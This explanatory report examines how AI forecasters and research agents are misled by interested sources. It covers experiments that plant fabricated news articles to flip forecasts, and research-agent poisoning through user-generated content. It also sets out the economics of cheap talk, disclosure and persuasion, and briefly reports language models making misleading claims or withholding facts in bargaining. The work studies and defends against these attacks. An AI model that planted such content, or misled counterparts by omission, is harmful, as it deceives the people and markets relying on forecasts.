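# Judging AI forecasters and research agents when their sources are strategically deceptive

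## What are AI forecasters and research agents, and what counts as a deceptive source?

An AI forecaster uses a language model to search for evidence about a future event and estimate the event's probability. A research agent uses the same kind of model to plan searches, read sources and write a report with citations. Both depend on documents that other people wrote, and some of those people are interested sources, meaning they gain or lose depending on what readers believe. Strategic deception means choosing what to publish, distort or withhold so that readers reach a false conclusion. Economists and historians have long studied how it works on people. Computer scientists have recently begun to test how it works on AI systems, mostly by planting false documents where a system will find them.

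One such test used the question "Will Tether be insolvent in 2025?" Tether is the company behind a cryptocurrency meant to hold its value at one dollar, so doubts about its reserves can move a lot of money. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) first gave a forecaster genuine news, and it put the probability at 0.15. They then added five fabricated articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings. The forecaster raised its probability to 0.95 and treated the articles' claims as confirmed in its written reasoning. A prediction market, where people bet on such questions, had put the chance at 0.09, and the answer turned out to be No. Lu and Zhang had no stake in the outcome, but anyone who had bet on Yes could have written and published the same articles without access to the forecaster.

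### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang's forecaster follows a common design with five steps. First, the model writes search queries, in this case five, and the system adds the question itself to the list. An outsider cannot see these queries but can guess them fairly well, because most people wondering about Tether's solvency would search for similar words.

The system then searches a collection of 17.4 million news articles, using only those from the 60 days before the forecast date, and retrieves the twenty closest in meaning to the queries. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system drops those with low ratings. This filter gives little protection against planted articles, which averaged 5.8 while genuine ones averaged 3.4. The planted articles scored higher because they were written for the question, and the rating measures how closely a text bears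 on it.

The model condenses the remaining articles into bullet points, which can keep a claim but omit who made it and how they would know. Finally, the model reasons to a probability in five separate runs, and the system reports the median. Taking the median removes the occasional outlier, but it does much less to correct a mistake in the bullet points, because all five runs use them.

Larger systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search separately, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. A supervisor model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Alur and colleagues had first asked a model simply to merge the forecasts, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave outliers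 too much weight. A final statistical correction pushes probabilities away from 0.5, since language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. If the correction doubles the log-odds, for example, a forecast of 0.70 becomes about 0.84. The Grok system from the company xAI averages eight independent forecasts without a supervisor.

Running more searches makes these systems more likely to retrieve an article planted by someone with a stake in the forecast. Ten agents with differently worded queries will find an article that one query misses. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt both systems and added a single fabricated article to the news archive, and the systems retrieved it in about nine runs out of ten. The supervisor can help if some agents missed the article or if other coverage contradicts it. The final correction pushes all forecasts towards the extremes,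 including those distorted by false information.

Forecasting agents read quickly and mostly skim. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a typical agent spent five or six minutes on a question, looked at 50 to 300 search snippets and read only 5 to 20 pages in full, at a cost of 14 to 55 cents. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander bought a commercial forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and listed 212 sources. Few buyers will check that many sources by hand for an $8 forecast.

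### From a question to a report

Research agents such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research answer open-ended questions. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides their work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. The planner splits the question into sub-questions and writes queries for each. After each batch of reading, it decides whether to follow something up, try another angle or stop, so retrieval may happen tens or hundreds of times in one session.

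This loop lets a source influence what the agent looks for next, which a source cannot do with the simple forecaster. For example, a document about an invented accounting scandal can lead the agent to research the scandal instead of whatever it would otherwise have looked up. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as updating a running store of plans, evidence and notes after each action. A false claim that enters the notes early can reappear in the final report without being checked again.

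During evidence integration, the agent discards duplicates, resolves conflicts and decides which claims to keep. Most systems leave credibility to the model's implicit judgement, according to Luo and colleagues. The agent then presents the remaining claims with citations in a report, where one false sub-conclusion among dozens of correct references is hard for a reader to spot.

Outsiders can write a fair amount of what these agents read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that 17–23% of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved for 176 questions came from platforms that carry user-generated content. Such platforms accounted for 12.1% of citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research.

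### How evaluators ordinarily judge them

Evaluators usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The event in the Tether question did not happen, so the forecast of 0.15 scores 0.15² = 0.0225, the market's 0.09 scores 0.0081, and the misled forecast of 0.95 scores 0.9025. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Evaluators average over hundreds of questions because a single score is weak evidence of skill. An event with a true chance of 20% still happens one time in five.

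A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time. That is a weaker virtue than it sounds. Suppose that ten companies face rumours of insolvency and three of them fail. A forecaster that says 30% for all ten is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. Another says 60% for five companies, three of which fail, and 0% for the other five, which all survive. It is perfectly calibrated too, but it scores 0.12. The difference of 0.09 is its refinement, the ability to tell one case from another. In general:

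Brier score = calibration error − refinement + spread of the outcomes

The last term depends only on how often the events happen (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), so the forecaster cannot change it. Liptay and colleagues found that the two virtues don't always occur together. Of the four agents they compared, the one running Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score (0.165, against 0.131 for the best). They compare that agent to a meteorologist who gives London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at a radar.

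A report has no single outcome to score. Zhu and colleagues note that evaluators grade its overall quality, check whether its citations are correct and test individual claims for accuracy. Citation checks are useful, since Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about half of the sentences from AI search engines had full support from the pages cited. But these checks only test whether a page supports the sentence that cites it, so a false claim about a reserve shortfall would pass if it cited a fabricated article reporting one. Luo and colleagues also note that three well-known tests of research ability, GAIA, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, include no adversary.

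### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

AI forecasters are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that takes half its questions from data series and half from prediction platforms. By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

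Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest of its own, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it pointed out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute had already listed the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more awkward objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters are given the market price. ForecastBench now reports results on a Brier Index. Always guessing 50% scores 50 on this index and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the market price as the forecast would score 70.93. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price,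 and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Some claims of parity rest on backtests, in which a system uses only news from before the outcome to answer questions that are already settled. In 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that their system tied with superforecasters in a backtest, although it trailed the market on a harder set of 1,610 questions. Answers can leak into a backtest because a search tool may return a page that was updated later, or the model's training data may include the outcome. Alur and colleagues built a detector for such leaks and also ran a small live test. Liptay and colleagues froze a collection of web pages for each question, which addresses leaks through the search tool but not through the model's memory. Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, still appeared to use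 later knowledge when it answered questions from October 2025.

Live contests avoid this problem, and they now show little difference between professional forecasters and bots. The forecasting website Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 in the summer round. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges language models close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support the same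 conclusion.

The best bots forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. A bot can do well on average and still be misled by sources with something to gain, and Liptay and colleagues found signs of this weakness. They had expert forecasters examine 130 of a strong agent's poorest forecasts. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. When the error was in modelling the world, the agent had usually misjudged leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they had announced.

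### What makes a source deceptive

One of the questions behind those errors was written in October 2025, and the agent answered it later from a frozen collection of web pages. The question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would call a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. When the question was written, the union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president promised that the next phase would be total, with no going back. The agent gave 72%, mainly because of that promise. But a union in negotiations gains if the government believes its threats, and at the same press conference the union had left the decision to a later meeting. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December that included a 40% pay rise. A more accurate forecaster had given 30%.

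The president may have been sincere at the time. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on its author's intent. A reader can rarely observe that intent but can often work out who stands to gain from being believed.

Honest errors and outdated information don't count as strategic deception, although either can do the same damage to a forecast. A journalist who misreads Tether's accounts may make the company look weaker or stronger than it is. Other journalists will make other mistakes, so errors partly cancel out across many reports, whereas deceptive reports all lean the way their author wants. Outdated information was once true, and a reader can catch it by checking the date carefully. Zhu and colleagues present their planted documents as a stand-in for misleading material already on the web, and they don't assume an attacker.

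Prompt injection is a separate problem that this report does not cover. An attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page, such as an order to answer 95%, to take control of the system. The fabricated articles in Zhang and Stadie's study contain false evidence but no instructions or forecast, so the model has to draw its own conclusion, as a human reader would.

Strategic deception takes several forms, which a company's reserves can illustrate:

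- Fabrication invents an event, such as a regulator's finding that no regulator ever made.
- Alteration changes one fact in a genuine article, say the size of the reserves. Zhang and Stadie call this a distortion.
- Selective truth reports three large withdrawals accurately and omits the larger deposits of the same week.
- Vagueness describes the reserves as "substantial" where a figure was available.
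- Flooding publishes many documents, either to make one claim look corroborated or to bury another. Lu and Zhang's articles came in several journalistic formats, among them the breaking report, the analysis and the regional reaction.
- Silence withholds the audit that would have settled the question.

Experimenters can imitate fabrication, alteration and flooding by adding documents to a collection. The other forms are harder to test because a selective or vague document may contain no false sentence for a fact-checker to catch, and silence leaves no document to examine.

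### The terms of the experiments

A planted document is one that somebody publishes, or that experimenters insert, to move a reader towards a chosen conclusion. The system answers a question without that document in the clean run and answers the same question with it in the attacked run. Exposure is the share of runs in which the planted document reaches the model. Adoption is the share of reports that endorse the planted false conclusion; Zhu and colleagues do not count a report that only mentions, quotes or refutes it. Reversal is the share of forecasts opposing the planted document in the clean run that switch to its side in the attacked run. If 60 of 100 clean forecasts opposed it and 45 of those 60 switched, reversal is 75%.

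A placebo document is a genuine or balanced document that experimenters add in the same way as a deceptive one, to separate the effect of deception from the effect of any new text. Lu and Zhang used five balanced articles per question for this purpose. Zhang and Stadie used a genuine news article, though they reserve the word "placebo" for a second clean run. Repeating the clean run also matters, because language models do not give the same answer every time. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on identical news with no planted article, 12% of its forecasts moved from one side of 0.5 to the other.

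## What can a reader learn from an interested source whose claims cannot be checked?

A company that people suspect of insolvency announces that its reserves are strong. Making the announcement takes almost no money or effort, and nobody outside the company can see the accounts. Economists call such a message cheap talk. An unsound company has at least as much reason to make the announcement as a sound one, so it gives a reader little reason to believe the company is sound. A reader can still learn something from cheap talk when the company and the reader want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a reader can learn in that case, and much of the later research on interested sources builds on it.

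### How much cheap talk can convey

In the model's standard example, the source knows a number x that the reader does not. It could be the strength of a company's reserves on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The source sends a message, and the reader then settles on an estimate, a. The reader wants the estimate to match x. The source wants it to exceed x by a fixed amount b, which is the source's bias. Each side loses the square of the distance from what it wants:

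Reader's loss = (a − x)²

Source's loss = (a − x − b)²

Both sides know b. If b is 0.12 and the company's reserves are at 0.40, the company wants the reader to estimate 0.52. An estimate of 0.90 would be too high for the company, perhaps because customers who expected that much would make demands it could not meet.

Exact, honest reporting cannot last here. If the reader believed whatever number the company gave, a company at 0.40 would report 0.52. A reader who expected this would subtract 0.12, but the company would then report 0.64 to get back to 0.52, and each further correction would lead to a larger exaggeration.

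Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the company can only say "weak", which readers take to mean below 0.26, or "strong", which they take to mean anything above. Readers estimate the midpoint of the range, which is 0.13 for "weak" and 0.63 for "strong". A company at 0.20 would like an estimate of 0.32. The only lie available to it, "strong", would put the estimate 0.31 too high, while "weak" puts it 0.19 too low, so the company admits that it is weak.

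The same reasoning determines where the boundaries must lie. With N messages, call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. A reader who learns only that x lies between two neighbouring boundaries estimates the midpoint. A source exactly at the boundary tᵢ must find the estimates on either side equally good, because otherwise sources close to the boundary would gain by sending the wrong message. Its preferred estimate, tᵢ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

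tᵢ + b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁) / 4

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Adding up the first i intervals gives the position of every boundary:

tᵢ = i·t₁ + 2i(i − 1)b

The last boundary has to equal 1, so N·t₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. The first interval must have a positive length, which is possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.48 with two messages and 1.44 with three, so at most two messages can work. Solving 2t₁ + 0.48 = 1 gives a boundary of 0.26. The reader's average squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability L. The expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. A reader who learned nothing would always estimate 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, so a message that nobody can check removes more than half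 of the loss.

Two messages require 4b < 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, and the reader learns nothing from it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the exact values for several smaller biases:

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries between them | Reader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
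| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

A reader can learn more from a source's unfavorable reports than from its favorable ones, because the boundaries between reports are closer together at the low end. With a bias of 0.12, "weak" narrows the reader's estimate of the company's reserves to a range 0.26 wide, while "strong" narrows it only to a range 0.74 wide.

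These are upper limits, because it is always possible that readers learn nothing, even when the source's bias is tiny. If readers ignore every message, the source has no reason to choose its words carefully, and readers are then right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the largest workable number of messages if they had to choose before the source learned x.

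The source would do better still if it could not lie. With a bias of 0.12 and two messages, its expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if it could bind itself to report x exactly. Once it knows x, though, it is tempted to exaggerate, and readers know this.

Someone who has bet on a company's insolvency wants readers to think insolvency is as likely as possible, whatever the truth. The bettor's interests don't overlap with the reader's, so a reader who knows that such a person wrote an article full of uncheckable claims should not change their forecast because of it.

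### When a signal is costly

An honest source can set itself apart by doing something that a dishonest one would find too expensive. The economist Michael Spence described the idea in 1973 using education. If studying is easier for able workers, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Expense alone is not enough. A signal separates honest from dishonest sources only if both of these hold:

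- An honest source gains more from being believed than the signal costs it.
- A dishonest source gains less from being believed than the signal costs it.

Suppose that being believed is worth $10 million to any company that holds customers' deposits. Paying out every withdrawal on demand for a month might cost a sound company $2 million in fees and an unsound one $50 million, because the unsound one would have to find the missing cash, so only the sound company will do it. A $3 million advertising campaign costs both the same, so both will buy it, and it won't help readers tell them apart.

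A signal with the same price for everyone can still help a reader tell honest sources from dishonest ones if the honest ones gain more from being believed. In a laboratory experiment, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders destroy some of their own money to back up a message. Senders preferred free messages, but as their interests moved further from the receivers', free messages tended to stop working, and senders with good news began to destroy money. A company hiding a fraud may well gain more from being believed than an honest company does, so a company's spending is weak evidence against fraud.

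Sources usually have some reason not to lie. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions the risk of an audit and a penalty, the work of falsifying figures, and people's dislike of lying. When he adds such a deterrent to the cheap-talk model, almost every source claims more than the truth, and readers mark the claims down by the right amount. A source that told the truth would suffer, because readers would mark its claim down too. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to give inflated recommendations when their firm does underwriting business with the company under review.

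A careful reader can decode the claims of sources with low values, because sources with different values make different claims. Sources cannot exaggerate past the top of the scale, so those with high values cluster at the highest claims, and the reader can tell them apart only roughly or not at all. This cluster grows as the deterrents to lying weaken, until nearly every source claims to be excellent. Claims approach the truth when the deterrents are very strong.

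Credulous readers can discourage exaggeration, much as a penalty for lying would. A source that wants readers to overestimate slightly runs the risk that some will take an inflated claim literally and end up with a higher estimate than it wants. But a source that wants the estimate to be as high as possible faces no such risk, and it would prefer an AI forecaster that takes claims at face value.

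The theory also implies that length and polish are weaker evidence than they used to be. An insider could once write a detailed twenty-page report on a company's reserves in a few days because the facts were at hand, while a fabricator had to invent consistent figures and write like an accountant. With a language model, either of them can now produce the report with almost no effort. If being believed is worth that effort, fabricators will produce one too. Honest sources still have to polish their reports, because a rough one would now look less reliable than it is.

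A reader should therefore give little weight to how polished a source's writing is, though automated filters may reward something close to polish, as the relevance filter in Lu and Zhang's forecaster did. Signals that a language model can't make easier to produce, such as paying out withdrawals or risking an established reputation, are still useful evidence.

### How a hostile source builds a reputation

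A reader who deals with the same source many times can compare its old claims with what happened later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a reader who is unsure of a source's motives and can judge them only by its behaviour. A source becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A hostile source may do this too, because it can later use the reader's trust to deceive them.

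A hypothetical newsletter would permanently lose its readers' trust if they caught it in a lie. Its owner could make $1,000 by misleading traders in any of ten quiet weeks, or $1 million by misleading them during a bank run in the eleventh. The owner would profit most by reporting accurately for ten weeks and lying during the bank run.

The newsletter's perfect record is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose half of all newsletters are hostile. If each hostile one had a 50% chance of lying every week, only one in 1,024 would go ten weeks without a lie, and a reader could be 99.9% sure that a newsletter with a clean record was friendly. If the hostile ones all wait until the bank run to lie, they have clean records too, and the chance that this one is friendly is still 50%.

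Reputation keeps a source honest as long as being believed in future is worth more to it than lying now. Sobel uses this to explain why long-term relationships can work without binding contracts. Even a hostile source has to report accurately until it lies if it wants to be believed, and the reader benefits from those reports. But an anonymous website has little to lose, because its owner can start again under another name. Even an old newspaper's record on small matters is little evidence that it can be trusted on a story that could make its owner a fortune.

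### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that both sides reason perfectly. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles played a simple version of the cheap-talk game for money. The sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most if the receiver overshot it by a set amount. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

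The results supported the main prediction. The correlation between the true number and the message fell from 0.92 when the sender wanted an overshoot of 0.5 to 0.39 when the sender wanted an overshoot of 4.

But theory predicts that last correlation should be zero, because cheap talk can't convey any information when interests are so far apart. Senders were more truthful than theory predicts, and receivers were more trusting. The correlation between the messages and the receivers' choices was 0.54, where theory also predicts zero.

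Receivers lost points by trusting the messages as much as they did. With an overshoot of 4, they earned 65.8 points per round on average, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The messages still contained useful information. When the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. Given the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, a receiver would earn about 70 points by taking that message at face value and about 80 by marking it down to 3. Discounting the claim would therefore have worked better than trusting or ignoring it.

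Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they were told. Others reasoned a step further. These senders sent the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and these receivers subtracted the sender's bias from the message. Cai and Wang could fit about three quarters of the players into types like these. Players showed no clear learning over a session of 31 rounds.

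Later experiments show the same broad pattern. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) summarize 25 years of them and conclude that people convey less information as interests diverge but don't behave as the equilibrium predicts. The evidence on receivers is more mixed. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) cite studies in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they gave them too little.

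The senders may have been honest for several reasons. Some people dislike lying, and Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the data best in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues. Ballyk found that many senders behaved as if receivers were not wary, mainly because they failed to think through how a receiver would respond to each message. Prompting them to do so reduced the mistake. I would not expect a professional with a large position in the market to need the prompt, or to be as reluctant to lie as a student playing for about $20.

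Language models reveal even more when they play the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave each of eight models the true number, its own bias and the payoff rule. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number exactly. But the receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that had already learned to make that correction, so vagueness would not have raised the models' payoffs. We can't infer from this result what the models would do if vagueness did raise them.

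### Where the open web differs from the model

The model's reader knows the source's bias. On the web, a reader often doesn't know who wrote an article, let alone what they stand to gain. Take the forecaster in Lu and Zhang's Tether example, which put the chance of insolvency at 0.15 before it read the fabricated articles. Suppose that it now reads one report of a reserve shortfall. Honest sources publish such a report if the company is insolvent and never otherwise, while hostile sources publish it either way. If a share h of sources is hostile, the forecaster should move to

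0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85h)

That comes to 0.26 if half of the sources are hostile, 0.64 if one in ten is, and 0.95 if one in a hundred is. The forecaster moved to 0.95. It had read five articles, but the same people had written all five, so they deserved no more weight than one. A forecaster that condenses articles into bullet points without naming the authors also loses its best evidence about h.

Knowing a source's bias helps a reader interpret its claims, but the claims may still mislead. In an experiment on biased recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh found that revealing an expert's incentives could improve communication but did not ensure unbiased advice.

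The model also assumes that the source and the reader have the same beliefs about x before any message arrives. A newcomer might instead assume that all companies of this kind have reserves between 0.5 and 1. "Strong" only means above 0.26, so the newcomer learns nothing from it and estimates 0.75, where a better-informed reader would estimate 0.63. The model's source also always knows x, but an outsider may not know whether a real source has any inside knowledge. Someone who invents a news story, for example, may know nothing about the company.

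Finally, the model has only one source, whereas rival sources on the web could expose each other's lies, especially if some can produce evidence that a reader can check. With cheap talk alone, competition can make matters worse. In *Trust me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) had senders compete in a laboratory game, and the senders lied a great deal without the receivers noticing.

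## What do checkable evidence, silence and agreement between sources add?

A company's announcement that its reserves are strong may be false, but if the company also publishes a signed audit, a reader can check it with the auditor. The company can withhold the audit but cannot safely alter it. Economists call such evidence "hard", and they have worked out what a reader should conclude when a source doesn't show any.

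### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose that every company has an audit that puts its reserves between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each company wants readers to estimate its reserves as high as possible. If no company published its audit, readers would estimate 0.5 for all of them, so every company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, readers know that any silent company is below 0.5 and estimate its reserves at 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends only when every company with any reserves has published and readers assume that a silent company has none.

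Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. In the companies' case, a company that readers underestimated would publish everything, so readers never underestimate a company that stays silent or vague. Readers who understand how companies behave are right on average, so they can't overestimate some companies without underestimating others. Their estimates must therefore all be correct. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

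The argument depends on readers assuming that anything a source withholds is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Readers also have to know that the source is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is rarely possible outside a model.

Publishing must also be free. If publishing costs a company as much as it would gain from a 0.05 rise in readers' estimate, companies below 0.10 stay silent and readers estimate 0.05 for them. When the cost varies unpredictably, full disclosure may remain possible in theory, but only because readers would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent, even though none does. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that this outcome fails a standard plausibility test whenever an outcome with some silence is also possible.

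Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a company shows its reserves for the best three of the past twelve months: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These average 0.8, but if the months are independent, the other nine could be anywhere below 0.7, and the reader should expect an average of about 0.46 for the year. A research agent that copies the three figures into its notes, but not the fact that the company chose them, can no longer make this correction.

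### When a source may have nothing to show

Some companies have no audit and cannot easily prove that they have none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or never had one.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a general formula for what a reader should believe after silence. Suppose that half of all companies have an audit, and those with reserves below some level t hide it. Of every 100 companies, 50 have no audit, and their reserves average 0.5. Another 50t are hiding an audit, and their reserves average t/2. The reader's estimate for a silent company is therefore

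(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

A company with reserves of exactly t must do equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so this estimate must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Companies hide every audit below 0.414. About 71 of the 100 companies are silent, but only 21 of them are hiding an audit, so the reader cannot assume that a silent company has a bad one.

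If a share p of companies has an audit, the same steps give t = q / (1 + q), where q is the square root of 1 − p:

| Share of companies with an audit | Companies hide audits below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 |
| 50% | 0.414 |
| 90% | 0.240 |
| 99% | 0.091 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even a small chance that a company has no audit protects the worst companies. When 99% of companies have an audit, those with reserves below 0.091 still withhold it.

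An AI forecaster may also find no audit because its search missed one that was published. The arithmetic is the same. If every company has an audit but the forecaster finds only half of the published ones, companies again hide every result below 0.414, and the forecaster should estimate 0.414 when it finds nothing. The forecaster therefore needs to know how thorough its search was, because finding no audit in a regulator's complete register is much stronger evidence than finding none in a few news searches.

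Incomplete records raise a similar problem. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes how new hedge funds trade with internal capital before they accept money from outsiders. Investors don't know when this trial period began, so a manager can leave out the early weeks if they went badly. In Jiang's model, managers sometimes include early losses they could have left out. If a long record and a short one look equally good at face value, investors trust the long one more because fewer managers could have produced it.

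### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An AI forecaster seldom gets such feedback, because it rarely learns what a silent company was hiding.

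Even a minority of trusting readers can lead companies to publish less, which leaves sceptical readers with less information too. Suppose again that every company has an audit, but one reader in five treats silence as no news and estimates 0.5. If companies care about readers' average estimate, those below about 0.17 now stay silent, although all of them would have published if every reader had been sceptical. If half of the readers are trusting, companies below 0.33 stay silent.

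Language models may have a similar weakness. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargained over a price, and in some conditions only one side had private information. The informed models rarely lied outright, but they made misleading claims or withheld facts that would have helped the other side. The uninformed models generally scored at or above the midpoint of the credulity scale, and prices moved against them. Another language model assigned these scores. The test also combined misleading claims with omissions, so it doesn't isolate how models interpret silence.

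### Choosing which evidence to create

A source can also influence a reader without lying or hiding anything, by choosing which evidence to create. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the result in full.

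With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that only half of these 60 are guilty, but a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor has made no false statement, and the judge knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

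The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions out of 100 from a rational judge. Averaged over the possible results of the investigation, the judge's probability of guilt must equal the 30% she started with. Here it is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To get more convictions, the prosecutor would need the judge to convict in some cases where her probability of guilt was below 50%. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

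The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes at 50%. A source that only wanted to raise the average forecast would gain nothing this way, because a rational forecaster's probabilities also average out to its starting probability. But a source could gain if someone acts when the forecast reaches a threshold, for example if a fund withdraws its deposits once the forecast chance of insolvency reaches 50%.

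These limits hold only if the reader understands the investigation. A judge who took every result at face value would convict all 100 defendants after a test that always pointed to guilt. The limits also require that the source cannot run several investigations and present the best result as the only one. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of medical journals, which require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. An AI forecaster that reads only a study's conclusion can be misled in the same way as the judge who takes every result at face value.

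Kamenica and Gentzkow also modelled a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician's choice of policy. Except in a borderline case, the lobbyist does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that if such studies help the lobbyists who fund them, the intended readers are probably not fully rational, the lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or the two sides' interests differ from those in the model.

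Language models can help a source choose what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to measure how well models change the stance of a reader simulated by a language model. Stronger models persuaded this reader more, and training made even a small model significantly more persuasive.

### Sources with opposed interests

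A reader may learn more from two sources when they want opposite things. Suppose a company and a trader who has bet against it both have the company's audit. The company will publish the audit if readers underestimate its reserves, and the trader will publish it if readers overestimate them. Readers then learn the true reserves even if they draw no conclusions from silence.

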